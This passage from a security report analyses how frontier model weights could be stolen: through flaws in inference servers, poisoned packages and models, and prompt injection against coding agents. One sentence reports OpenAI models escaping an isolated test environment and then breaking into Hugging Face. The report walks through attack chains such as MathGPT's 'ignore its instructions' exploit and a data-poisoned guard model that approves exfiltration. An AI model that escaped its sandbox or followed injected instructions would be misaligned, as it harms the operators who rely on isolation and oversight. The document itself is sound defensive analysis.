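3. By altering the data there, the attacker can corrupt the server's memory and eventually run their own code. Wiz described the general approaches but withheld the details.
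4. The attacker's code now has the server's permissions. Triton has to read the models it serves, so the attacker can read them too.
5. The attacker copies the files and exfiltrates them.

Wiz names model theft as a possible result but doesn't report having stolen a model. An attacker who controls the server can read the weights with little further effort, but whether they can copy them out depends on the victim's network and on whether anyone notices.

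NVIDIA rated two of the three flaws as high severity and the third as medium, SecurityWeek reports. A security team that fixes critical flaws first would have left all three for later, even though together they gave an outsider control of the server. Wiz reported the chain on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA published a fix 81 days later.

Other Triton flaws required fewer steps. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, describes one that let an attacker run code by manipulating a model's name in the management interface. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) judged that the attack could be automated and that its technical impact would be total, but recorded no exploitation.

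### What attackers have actually done

The best-documented attack through a model server took place on 8 November 2026 at NEAR AI (2026), a company that runs open models for customers. Someone exploited a remote code execution flaw in SGLang on one of the company's inference servers. From there they reached an internal system and downloaded account details for about 100 users. They also took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents, and could have watched requests passing through the server that day.

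NEAR AI had sold some of this processing as confidential. It ran SGLang inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the hardware seals off from the rest. According to NEAR AI's report, this protects data from the operator and the host, but not from a flaw in the software inside. Weights are exposed to the same flaws, because the model server needs to read them. NEAR AI doesn't list weights among the losses, and a thief would have had little reason to take them because it serves open models. At a company with secret weights, the main step left for an attacker in the same position would have been getting the files out.

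NEAR AI has not given the CVE number of the SGLang flaw used to breach it, according to The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026). In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026) had listed a critical flaw that let remote attackers run code through SGLang versions 0.5.10 to 0.5.22, but nothing published so far connects that flaw to the breach.

In June 2026, CISA confirmed more attacks, this time on LiteLLM, a gateway that companies use to send requests to many models. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) reports that the flaw let any user with a valid key run commands on the gateway's machine. Researchers at Horizon3.ai found that a second flaw, in a library LiteLLM relies on, removed the need for a key. The gateway stores its owner's keys to commercial models but no weights.

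The table below separates demonstrations from attacks.

| Flaw | Severity (CVSS) | Exposure | Were weights within reach? | Use by attackers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triton chain, 2025 | 8.1 for the main flaw | Over 25,000 companies use Triton | Yes, though Wiz reported no theft | None reported | Wiz; BeyondMachines |
| Pickle messages in TensorRT-LLM, 2025 | 9.3 | Part of the pattern behind Oligo's search for open connections | Yes, once code runs on the server | Demonstration only | Oligo Security |
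| GPUBreach, 2026 | No score | Shown on one workstation GPU | Yes, and researchers leaked some | Demonstration only | Security Affairs |
| Ollama memory leak, 2026 | 9.1 | Probably over 300,000 servers | Not the stated risk, which is keys and conversations | None reported | The Hacker News |
| Infrastructure Controller, 2026 | 9.8 for the worst flaw | All versions up to 1.9 | Possibly, through control of servers | None reported | Security NEXT |
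| LiteLLM, 2026 | No score given | Companies running older versions | No, only keys to models | Confirmed by CISA | Help Net Security |
| SGLang at NEAR AI, 2026 | No score given | One company's servers | Probably, but the models were open | Confirmed by the victim | NEAR AI |

CISA keeps a public list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. According to the database entries *vLLM 0.8.3* and *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server <= 26.02*, the list did not include a vLLM flaw from February 2026 or a Triton flaw from May 2026 that lets attackers bypass authentication. Their absence means only that CISA had not confirmed any attacks using them.

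In the confirmed attacks, the intruders took computing power, credentials and customer data. These are easy to use or sell, whereas running a stolen frontier model requires a lot of hardware. A state might target the weights instead.

### Does Ray belong with planted flaws?

RAND classifies Ray under intentional supply-chain compromise, even though nobody seems to have planted its flaws. Ray fits the vector for existing flaws, which RAND explicitly defines to include flaws anywhere in the supply chain.

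One argument for RAND's choice is that Ray is an outside component whose flaws let attackers compromise models. A tampered model, like a tampered package, could harm whoever uses it next. But tampering is something an attacker might do after breaking in, and if that determined the classification, almost any flaw that lets someone run code on a training cluster would count as a supply-chain compromise.

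Planted changes and accidental flaws require different defences. A developer can often detect a planted change by checking that a package matches what its maintainers released, but this check can't detect an accidental flaw, because the flaw is in the official release. LiteLLM has suffered both kinds of attack. Users could fix the 2026 flaw by upgrading, but in March of that year attackers had published malicious versions, and anyone who installed one received the attackers' code.

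The copied pickle code is harder to classify. The flaw spread from one supplier to another, as a planted one might, but nobody intended it. Intent still seems the best basis for classification, even if investigators can't always establish it.

### Is this software weaker than other software?

RAND argues that AI infrastructure is probably more vulnerable than other infrastructure because it is new. It cites frequent high-severity flaws in GPU drivers, the lack of public programmes that pay people for finding them, and the extensive dependencies of tools such as PyTorch and NVIDIA's CUDA. RAND doesn't compare how many flaws equally thorough searches find in AI software and other software, which would be a proper test of the claim.

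The type of flaw gives its claim some support. Python programmers have long known that pickle is unsafe with untrusted data, and hard-coding passwords is a beginner's mistake. Yet several of the main model servers shared the pickle flaw, and NVIDIA was still removing built-in credentials in September 2026.

Older software has had serious flaws too. On 18 November 2026, researchers disclosed five critical flaws in NGINX, a web server behind more than 225 million websites, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Critical Vulnerabilities Found in NGINX*. One had gone undetected since 2015. Some of the researchers used AI models in their search, a practice that will probably increase the number of known flaws in every kind of software.

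Attackers seem at least as interested in ordinary software as in machine-learning software. In October 2026, Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit a flaw in the programming language PHP four days before the flaw was publicly disclosed. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* describes a later campaign that took control of 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls, whose management interface runs on PHP. Firewalls like these may stand between the internet and a company's model servers.

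RAND's claim is therefore persuasive about careless design but unproven about the number of flaws. A flaw's location may matter more to someone guarding weights, because an attacker who breaks into a model server is already in a program that can read them, whereas one who breaks into a web server usually still has to find them.

### Defences

The surest protection against unsafe deserialisation is a format that can't carry instructions. Meta replaced pickle messages with JSON, and Modular used a similar format called msgpack. NVIDIA instead made TensorRT-LLM check each message for a code that only a holder of a secret key can produce. This blocks messages from anyone without the key, but if the software still uses pickle to read messages that pass the check, anyone who steals the key can run code. For weight files, the safetensors format stores the numbers without any instructions. The Ollama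 flaw involved GGUF, a model format that doesn't depend on pickle, so developers who avoid pickle still need to check a file's stated sizes before reading it.

Management interfaces need a login and should accept connections only from a private network. If the software has no built-in login, as with Ollama, an authentication proxy can block unauthorized users. Companies also need to scan their own addresses from outside their networks, because customers may expose services on them. For instance, customers of the cloud provider Voltage Park had set up all 71 exposed GPU monitoring tools that Lava linked to the provider.

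To prevent leaks between GPU users, an operator can reserve each GPU for one customer and clear its memory between jobs. NVIDIA recommended error-correcting memory after an earlier Rowhammer attack by the Toronto team. Driver updates also matter, because GPUBreach needs driver flaws to move from the GPU to the rest of the computer.

Some flaws will get past all of these measures, so a model server should have access only to the models it serves and very limited ways to send data out. Those limits need testing. In one of Amazon's environments for running AI-written code, the security company BeyondTrust found that programs without network access could still look up internet addresses and hide data in those lookups. Amazon called this intended behaviour and advised customers to use a stricter network setting, according to The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable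 Data Exfiltration* (2026). Like side-channel attacks, such lookups are too slow for whole weight files but could carry a decryption key.

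## How is the machine-learning supply chain compromised on purpose?

In RAND's second AI-specific vector, the attacker plants a weakness in something an AI developer is likely to use, such as a software package or a downloaded model, and waits for the developer to adopt it. The intruders at NEAR AI instead exploited an existing flaw in its model server.

### What an attacker can plant

| Entry point | How the developer brings it in | What the attacker gains |
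|---|---|---|
| Software package | Installs or updates it, often automatically | Code running with the permissions of whoever installed it |
| Shared notebook | Opens it and runs the code inside | The files and accounts connected to that session |
| Downloaded model | Runs its setup script or loads an unsafe file | Code running on the user's machine |
| Training data and annotations | Trains a model on them | Influence over the model's behaviour, but no access to a machine |
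| Hardware | Installs it in a computer or data centre | Potentially everything the machine handles, including decrypted weights |

Most of the public cases involve packages. A program usually relies on several packages, known as its dependencies, and each may rely on others, so a developer can install a malicious package without having heard of it.

Researchers often share worked examples as notebooks, which are documents that mix text with code the reader can run. Google Colab runs notebooks in Google's cloud, and RAND describes malicious ones there that could get into a reader's Google Drive and steal data. The drive is unlikely to contain a frontier model but might contain a file of passwords.

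Annotation suppliers label or grade the examples that a model learns from. RAND lists annotations as a target but gives no example, and it leaves data poisoning out of its 38 vectors. These choices are consistent only if tampered labels can help someone steal weights, which is possible when the model trained on them is used as a security check. A supplier whose staff have accounts on the developer's systems is a more ordinary risk, and RAND covers it in the general supply-chain category.

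Tampered hardware could give attackers the deepest access, because a GPU has to work with decrypted weights. RAND cites no case of a tampered GPU. Its closest evidence is a 2013 Washington Post report that US spy agencies planned to place millions of "implants", some physical. RAND also mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Getting an altered chip into a particular company's order would probably take far more money and influence than buying that cable.

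### PyTorch-nightly, December 2022

PyTorch's developers publish stable versions of their framework and "nightly" builds, which contain the latest changes for testing. In 2022 the nightly build depended on a package called torchtriton. The developers kept this package on their own index, a server that supplies packages to pip, Python's installation program. An attacker replaced the package, and PyTorch later explained how.

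1. Someone registered the name torchtriton on PyPI, the main public index for Python, and uploaded a malicious package there.
2. When users installed the nightly build, pip chose the package on PyPI over the real one, because PyPI took precedence over other indexes. This trick is known as dependency confusion.
3. The malicious program ran once some other code loaded the package, which PyTorch didn't do by default.
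4. It collected the user's name, the machine's name and its environment variables, which are settings that often include passwords and keys. It also read up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory and the user's SSH keys, which open connections to other machines.
5. It sent everything to an outside server inside encrypted DNS queries, the lookups that computers use to find internet addresses.

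The attack affected people who installed PyTorch's nightly build on Linux through pip between 25 and 30 December. The stable version was not affected. After learning of the attack on 30 December, PyTorch's developers switched to a dependency with a new name and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat. According to Wiz (2022), the malicious package's creator said they had meant no harm and had deleted the data. Nobody else could easily verify this, so victims still had good reason to replace their keys.

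The program could not have stolen a frontier model. It ignored files of 99,999 bytes or more, so 1,000 files would total less than 100 megabytes, or one twenty-thousandth of a 2-terabyte model. Where it ran was more worrying than what it took, because a malicious dependency running in the same process as PyTorch could try to read the weights from memory.

### The fake Privacy Filter, May 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. The following month an imitation appeared on Hugging Face under the account Open-OSS. Its model card, the page that describes a model, copied OpenAI's almost word for word.

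The page had instructions to download the files and run a script to start the model. According to The Hacker News (2026), the script fetched a command from a public text-sharing site, and the command started a series of downloads that ended with an information stealer on Windows computers. The stealer took screenshots and collected data from web browsers, cryptocurrency wallets and the chat program Discord. Because the command was on another site, the attackers could change the malware without editing the repository.

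The imitation reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours. Hugging Face later disabled the repository. The attackers may have inflated both numbers to make it look trustworthy, so the download count is not a reliable measure of the number of victims. The security company HiddenLayer investigated the attack. Researchers found six more repositories with a similar script, some named after popular Qwen and DeepSeek models.

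The attackers targeted wallets and browser data, which suggests that they wanted money. An AI company's employee could still have lost something more valuable, such as a cloud account login stored in the browser.

### Packages that steal keys

Earlier attackers sometimes stole only computing power. In December 2024, someone broke into the PyPI account for Ultralytics YOLO11, an image-recognition model, and uploaded two versions containing a cryptocurrency miner. Ultralytics removed them and released a clean version, but users soon reported two more infected ones, according to TechRadar's *Popular Python AI library hacked to deliver malware*.

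In 2026 attackers twice used LiteLLM, the gateway to many companies' models, to collect credentials. The first attack began on 19 March, when a criminal group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua. After an earlier breach, Aqua had replaced its stolen credentials over several days instead of cancelling them all at once. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), Aqua thinks the intruder could have used a credential that still worked to steal the replacements.

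LiteLLM used Trivy in its build pipeline, the automated system that tests and publishes new versions. According to a Python security advisory reproduced by Openwall (2026), the compromised Trivy scanner exposed a token, a digital key for an online account. On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. The malware searched for SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and Kubernetes access tokens, and sent what it found to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. PyPI quarantined both versions after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

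Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, was the first to report the attack. According to FutureSearch, his code editor had automatically fetched LiteLLM minutes after the upload because an add-on depended on the package without specifying a version. The malware ran whenever Python started, but it also started Python itself, so it kept launching more copies until his machine crashed. FutureSearch called this a bug in the malware. Without it, the malicious versions might have stayed online longer.

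The attackers stole a lot of data in only 40 minutes. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. A single employee's password could be enough to link a domain to the archive, so the number doesn't show how many companies had intruders in their systems.

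On 21 October attackers published another malicious version, this time by exploiting a mistake from May. Someone at LiteLLM had put a configuration file in a public repository, and the file contained the master key to an experimental internal platform. The team flagged the exposed keys, but nobody cancelled the master key. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) describes what followed, based on LiteLLM's own investigation. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the platform and take a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner. That token gave the attacker access to every LiteLLM repository and helped them obtain tokens from two engineers. The attacker then started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

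About 49,000 downloads followed in less than two hours. The new malware searched for cloud credentials and the login files of AI tools such as Codex and Claude. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon credentials could access, which looks like preparation for LLMjacking.

RAND's table separates AI-specific attacks from general supply-chain attacks, but these two attacks span both categories. LiteLLM belongs to the ML stack, while Trivy scans ordinary software, and the March malware would have worked in almost any Python project. A security team that assigned the two categories to different people could easily miss a chain like this.

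### From a stolen key to the weights

An infected laptop or build server is unlikely to hold a frontier model, but it may hold keys to the storage where one is kept. Because these keys are small, malware can send them out with little chance of being noticed.

The attacker still needs a key with permission to read the weights, a storage system that accepts the key from their location, and enough time to copy the files. Copying a frontier model takes hours even over a fast connection, so a company may interrupt the theft if it cancels stolen keys quickly, but probably won't if it takes several days, as Aqua did.

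Stolen keys can also spread the attack to another supplier. Trivy's compromise let attackers publish LiteLLM releases, which then collected keys from LiteLLM's users. A frontier developer could lose credentials this way even if it never dealt with the company where the attack began.

None of the published accounts of these attacks reports stolen weights, though one case involved a model developer's own software. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of Mistral's Python package during a campaign that also hit more than 170 JavaScript packages, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Customers use the package to send requests to Mistral's API, so it doesn't contain the company's weights.

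This is only weak evidence that the weights were safe. The maintainers of a package can count its downloads, but they can't see what thieves do with each stolen key. A company that found an intruder in its weight storage also might not announce it. But the known uses of stolen credentials, such as testing access to paid models, suggest that these attackers wanted quick profits.

### When a model guards the weights

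RAND makes an exception for AI models that work as security checks, which give attackers another route from the supply chain to the weights. Suppose a company uses a model to inspect data leaving its network. An attacker bribes someone at an annotation supplier to label suspicious transfers with some unusual feature as harmless, so the model learns to approve transfers that have it. Months later, an intruder sends out the weight files in a form that has this feature, and the model approves them. The attacker still needs a separate break-in, because the tampered labels don't give access to the files.

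RAND doesn't report a real case of this, although Anthropic's experiment with hidden triggers makes the first half plausible. The genuine Privacy Filter shows that developers download models to protect data. A tampered copy could have let selected secrets through while working normally on everything else. The fake Privacy Filter used an easier method and installed a stealer.

Trivy is a partly comparable case from ordinary software. Its users ran it to make their systems safer, which gave it access to valuable secrets. A developer can reduce the danger by not letting one model make the final decision. For instance, a fixed limit on outgoing data would still stop a multi-terabyte transfer that the model had wrongly approved.

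### Which defences would have worked?

No single precaution would have stopped all four of the attacks below.

| Defence | PyTorch-nightly | Fake Privacy Filter | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight files that can't carry code | No | No, the malware came through a script | No | No |
| Checking a signature | Only if PyTorch had signed torchtriton | Only if OpenAI had signed the original | Only if LiteLLM had signed its packages | No, LiteLLM's pipeline signed the malware |
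| Accepting only a known version and file | Yes, if recorded before 25 December | No, users were downloading something new | Yes | Yes |
| Waiting a day before installing | No, the package was available for five days | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |

Safe formats such as safetensors solve only the problem that pickle creates. They can't make an accompanying script safe or reveal that someone has changed the model's behaviour.

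A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved a file and that nobody has altered it since. In *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, LiteLLM's chief executive, Krrish Dholakia, described how the project began signing its container images after the March attack. The project also moved releases to a separate repository and stopped using long-lived credentials to publish on PyPI. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* adds that only an account tied to one office laptop could publish a release until the week of the October attack, when the team relaxed this rule so that two engineers could send out daily fixes.

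In October, thieves controlled LiteLLM's own pipeline, which "built, signed and published" the malicious version with a genuine signature (LiteLLM, 2026). LiteLLM replaced the signing key two days later. Its *Docker Image Security Guide* advises users to trust the old key only on images published before the malicious release. In November the project switched to signatures that don't rely on a stored key, so there is no key to steal, but someone who takes over the approved release process could probably still produce a valid signature.

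Provenance, a record of the source code and build process behind a file, would have been more useful in October. The build record for the container image named its source as "Berri-AI/litellm", while the real repository is "BerriAI/litellm". An automatic check against the correct name could have caught the extra hyphen. In March, the malicious versions had no matching release on GitHub. PyPI adopted signed provenance records in November 2024, and NVIDIA's NGC catalogue adopted model signing in July 2025, according to Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* (2025). Users benefit only if they check these records and signatures.

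Pinning means telling the installer to accept one exact version of a package. LiteLLM's official container image used pinned dependencies, so the March attack didn't affect it. A careful developer also records each file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the contents change, because an attacker might upload a different file under the same name and version number. Pinning delays security fixes along with malware, so someone has to review updates regularly. A one-day wait also delays fixes, and it works only if somebody else discovers the malware first.

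Scanning for malicious code is useful but limited. The script in the fake Privacy Filter repository fetched its malware, a stealer, from elsewhere, so a scan of the repository alone could not have examined it. The stealer also checked whether it was running in a virtual machine, where researchers often test suspicious programs, and tried to switch off some of Windows' monitoring. Code scanning is even less likely to find harmful behavior that a model learned from tampered labels, because there may be no malicious code to find.

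To protect weights, limiting what each key can do may matter more than catching every bad package. If the keys on laptops and build servers can't read the weights in storage, an attacker who steals those keys has to find another way to reach them. Short-lived keys reduce the risk further, since they may expire before a thief can use them. When a company discovers a theft, it needs to cancel every exposed key at once, including keys that seem unimportant. LiteLLM's master key belonged to an experimental platform, and it still worked more than four months after the team noticed the leak.

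## How can a prompt make a system run an attacker's code?

Prompt-triggered code execution is the third of RAND's AI-specific vectors and the only form of prompt injection on its list. The attacker only has to supply text, whereas a malicious package works only if somebody installs it. A language model reads the text and writes code or commands, and software connected to the model runs them.

### Why models mix up data and instructions

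An application built on a language model usually sends it a prompt that combines text from several sources, such as the developer's instructions, the user's message and a web page or file. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types malicious text into the application. In an indirect one, the attacker puts the text in something the model will read later. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). A recruiter asks a model to score job applicants' CVs, and one applicant hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. If the model follows that instruction, the applicant has influenced the recruiter's system without having access to it.

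The model can't reliably distinguish the recruiter's instructions from the applicant's because it receives both as one sequence of tokens. If s is the recruiter's instructions and d is the document, the model calculates P(next token | s, d), the probability of each possible next token given everything before it, so any token in d can change that probability. Developers can put markers around d and train the model to ignore instructions inside them. But the markers are also tokens, and the training only reduces the chance that the model follows the hidden line.

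Telephone networks once had a similar problem. They carried control signals on the same channel as callers' voices, so someone could send the network commands by whistling into a phone. According to Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), the problem could not be fixed until AT&T redesigned its switches. A standard adopted in the 1980s then moved the control signals to a separate channel.

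Databases had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for text such as a name. Programmers solved it with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so that the database never treats the typed text as part of it. David C thinks prompt injection may never have such a complete solution. A database has one process for carrying out commands and another for storing data, whereas a language model only predicts the next token.

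### MathGPT and LangChain

Prompt injection doesn't run code by itself. MITRE ATLAS records a case in which an attacker hid instructions on a web page in size-zero font. When a user had the page open, Microsoft's Bing Chat talked like a pirate and tried to get the user's personal details. The hidden text controlled the conversation but didn't run any code on the user's computer.

An attacker can do much more if the application runs code the model writes. MathGPT was a public web application that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer maths questions. GPT-3 was poor at exact calculation but did better when it wrote a program to work out the answer. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, MathGPT had GPT-3 turn each question into Python code, ran the code and showed the user both the code and the answer.

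A MathGPT user saw the code on the screen and suspected that the application was running it directly. To test this, they told GPT-3 to ignore its instructions and print a greeting, and GPT-3 wrote code to print one. They then asked for code to display the server's environment variables. The application ran that code too, and the output included the application's GPT-3 API key. They also made it run code that never finished, which is a way to take the application offline.

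MITRE points out that an attacker could have used the key to run GPT-3 at MathGPT's expense. The person reported the flaw instead, and the teams behind MathGPT and its hosting platform, Streamlit, replaced the key and began to filter certain prompts. Replacing the key made the old one useless, but the filter was a weak defence because attackers can reword a request. Running the code with a time limit, on a machine that held no keys, would have prevented most of the damage even if the injection succeeded.

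LangChain, an open-source library for building applications on language models, had a component called llm_math that also turned questions into Python and ran it. NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* (2023) describes how the company's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, exploited this design. When the team phrased the input as an order instead of a question, the model passed the team's code on to be run. The code in the demonstration displayed the contents of a file, but almost any other Python would have worked. The flaw's severity score was 9.8 out of 10.

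An outsider had already reported the llm_math flaw on LangChain's public GitHub page on 30 January 2023, and two more reports followed in February. NVIDIA requested an official vulnerability number at the end of March because the flaw was severe and LangChain had not dealt with it immediately. NVIDIA's team also found a component that would send requests to web addresses the attacker chose and another that would run the attacker's database commands. LangChain fixed the llm_math flaw and later removed all three components from its core library.

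The components seem to have been mainly examples of what LangChain could do, so the flaws affected only services that used them. But the mistake was common. Researchers found 20 remote code execution flaws in 11 such frameworks, according to PromptRiskDB's *LLMSmith*. They also showed that prompt injection could exploit such flaws in applications on the public internet.

MathGPT and llm_math were designed to run code that the model wrote. In other cases, ordinary software that was never meant to execute a model's output does so because it fails to check the text. RAND classifies this second case as a flaw in the ML stack and compares it to a 2017 flaw in Apache Struts, a framework for web applications. The distinction matters little to a defender, since the attacker controls the output in both cases. For both, NVIDIA advises treating all model output as if it came from whoever was able to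 put text into the prompt.

### Coding agents

Running code written by a model was an unusual feature in 2023, but it is the main purpose of a coding agent. The agent combines a model with a harness, the software that lets the model read and edit files and run commands. It also reads a lot of text written by strangers, including documentation, code and "issues" (bug reports and requests that anyone can post on a public software project).

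In a 2025 demonstration, NVIDIA's red team put a malicious script in an issue on a fake project, and a developer asked Anthropic's Computer Use agent to resolve the project's open issues. The agent ran the script, which gave the attacker remote control of the machine, according to Expert Insights' *NVIDIA Demonstrates AI Agent Exploits*. Anthropic's demo version of the agent came with a warning to use a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach.

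Another flaw disclosed that year affected Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The agent could create some sensitive settings files without asking the user, so hidden text in a downloaded project could lead to remote code execution. *Prompt Injection*, an article by the software vendor Vexlint, gives the flaw's severity as 9.8. Cursor now lets companies run agents in a sandbox and stop them from running commands automatically.

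In August 2026 the security company Novee presented attacks on agents that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were running in their own GitHub repositories, with default settings. The attacks started from a single issue posted by a stranger. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, describes the results:

- **Anthropic's Claude Code:** The attackers could run code, read any file on the machine and steal credentials for GitHub and Anthropic's API. Anthropic issued several patches.
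- **Google's Gemini CLI:** The attackers could get around restrictions on the agent's commands and steal credentials, which might have let them tamper with software that other people install. Google changed how the agent decides what to trust when no human is present.
- **OpenAI's Codex:** The attackers could write instructions into a file that the agent read again at later stages of its work. OpenAI separated the stages in its own repository.

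The Google flaw appears to be the one in an April advisory, OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), which gives it the maximum severity of 10.0. According to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*, a later flaw in Claude Code let attackers hide stolen data in requests to a Hugging Face repository they controlled. A company that blocks unfamiliar websites could easily miss this, because AI developers have good reasons to allow connections to Hugging Face.

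Agents that look for security flaws are also vulnerable. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* (2026) describes an attack on Claude Code and Codex that works if a user only asks the agent to assess a third-party library. Text in the library then leads the agent to run the attacker's code. The attack worked with several models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the problem persists in newer models.

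### How far is the code from the weights?

The answer depends mostly on where the agent runs.

| Where the agent runs | What the attacker's code reaches first | What still protects the weights |
|---|---|---|
| On a customer's computer | The customer's files, passwords and API keys | The weights are on the provider's servers, behind the inference API |
| In a code-running service hosted by the model's provider | A temporary sandbox | The sandbox and the controls on the provider's internal network |
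| In a model developer's public repository | Source code and perhaps the credentials for publishing it | Separate permissions for weight storage |
| In a model developer's training cluster | Running jobs and perhaps their checkpoints | File permissions and limits on outgoing data |

MathGPT belongs in the first row because it sent its questions to OpenAI and had no copy of GPT-3. Even complete control of its server would not have exposed the weights. The most useful thing to steal was the API key, which gives a thief no more access to the model than an ordinary customer has.

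Attackers can sometimes steal a key without running any code. NVIDIA reported in October 2025 that its red team still found applications that automatically display images linked in a model's answer. Injected text can make the model put a secret in an image's web address, which the user's browser sends to the attacker's server when it loads the image. Like the CamoLeak vulnerability in GitHub's coding assistant, this method falls outside RAND's vector.

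Novee's attacks came closer, because they involved model developers' own systems. The reported outcomes were still code execution, stolen credentials and software tampering. An Anthropic API key lets its holder query Claude but not download its weights. Tampering may have been the more promising route to the weights, because Anthropic's researchers use Claude Code. A malicious release might have run on their computers and collected any credentials it found there. Nobody has shown that this would have worked, and staff may use a different version from the public one.

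No public case of prompt-triggered code execution appears to have led to stolen weights. But no theft of a closed frontier model's weights by any method has been confirmed, so prompts may be no worse a route than others. The public cases show that attackers can run code and steal credentials, but nobody has publicly demonstrated the remaining steps to the weights inside a frontier developer's network.

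Those steps may become shorter as developers give agents more work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging as of May, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure measures how much Anthropic relies on agents but not what they can access, since an agent can write code without permission to read weight files.

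One incident in the same article better illustrates how much access an agent can have. A routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, tested one setting after another and found the cause in about two hours, which Anthropic estimates would normally have taken two to three days. It is unclear from the article whether Claude could read checkpoints or send data outside the company. But an agent that can change settings on live training jobs is much closer to the weights than one that answers bug reports on a public website.

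An attacker would still need to get text in front of such an agent, perhaps by putting it in an open-source library that the developer uses or in an error message that the library produces. Instead of making the agent run something immediately, the injected text could make it add a subtle flaw to the code it writes, which the attacker could exploit after the company had merged and deployed that code.

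Code review might catch the flaw. Anthropic has a Claude reviewer read every proposed change before it is merged, and estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs were presumably accidental, and a deliberately hidden flaw could be harder to find. The reviewer is also a language model, so text that misled the agent might mislead it too. Human reviewers don't share this weakness, but Anthropic expects human review to become a bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can check it.

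### Can developers contain injected prompts?

David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its permissions on behalf of someone who has fewer. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but he doubts they can fix it in a language model. He warns against relying on filters that look for suspicious phrases, because there are endless ways to reword an attack. Marking outside text as data makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

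Measurements of how often attacks succeed support his pessimism. AI Productivity's *AI Coding Agents Have an 85% Prompt Injection Success Rate Problem* cites a January 2026 review of 78 studies, which found that attackers who adapted their methods succeeded against coding assistants more than 85% of the time. Vexlint reports on an academic test of 314 attacks against two products, each with two models:

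| Model | In Cursor | In GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 69.1% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 41.1% |

Both accounts are second-hand, and the models in the table date from 2025, so these numbers are a poor guide to current agents. The differences within the table are more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro had both the highest and the lowest rate, depending on which product it ran in, so developers may be able to reduce the danger considerably without changing the model.

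A lower success rate helps less if the attacker can keep trying. If a defence cuts the chance of success to 1% per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts still has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. Attackers can also practise elsewhere. MITRE ATLAS records an exercise in which researchers tested their prompts on a public model API before attacking an email assistant that used the same model. Practice is less useful against an internal agent with unfamiliar tools and settings. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because they may reveal an attacker who is still refining the attack.

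NVIDIA's researchers accept that injections will succeed and try to limit the harm. In *From Prompts to Pwns*, Lynch and Harang (2025) tell developers to assume that an attacker can control the model behind an agent and to choose the agent's tools very carefully. Since 2023 NVIDIA has recommended limiting each action to the permissions of the least-privileged person whose text is in the prompt. David C favours a similar rule. If the companies in Novee's research had followed NVIDIA's rule, an agent reading a stranger's issue could have done only what the stranger could do, and would have held no valuable credentials for an attacker to steal.

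The two views are compatible. The difficulty is that useful agents often need broad permissions. An agent that debugs live training jobs needs access to them, and it may have to read documentation and error messages written by outsiders. Under NVIDIA's rule, the agent would lose that access in the middle of the job if it read a stranger's web page. One way around this is to have one agent read outside material without access to the cluster, and another work on the cluster without reading that material. As the Codex flaw shows, this can fail if both agents use the same writable files, because the attacker's instructions can pass from one to the other.

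Isolation can also fail. Gemini CLI had a list of permitted commands, and attackers got around it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had first escaped from an isolated test environment. But a hole in a sandbox is an ordinary software flaw that a developer can find and patch, while nobody knows how to patch a model so that it never follows an attacker's instructions. Isolation is therefore the better place to spend effort, provided the developer uses several layers and doesn't rely completely on any one of them.

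Narrow permissions on weights may interfere relatively little with an agent's work. An agent that repairs a crashing job needs to stop and restart it but rarely needs to read the weights. The job itself must read them, though, so an agent that can change the job's code can also read them indirectly. Those changes need approval from a person, or from a check that doesn't depend on a model reading the attacker's text.

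## How much of a model can be computed from its answers?

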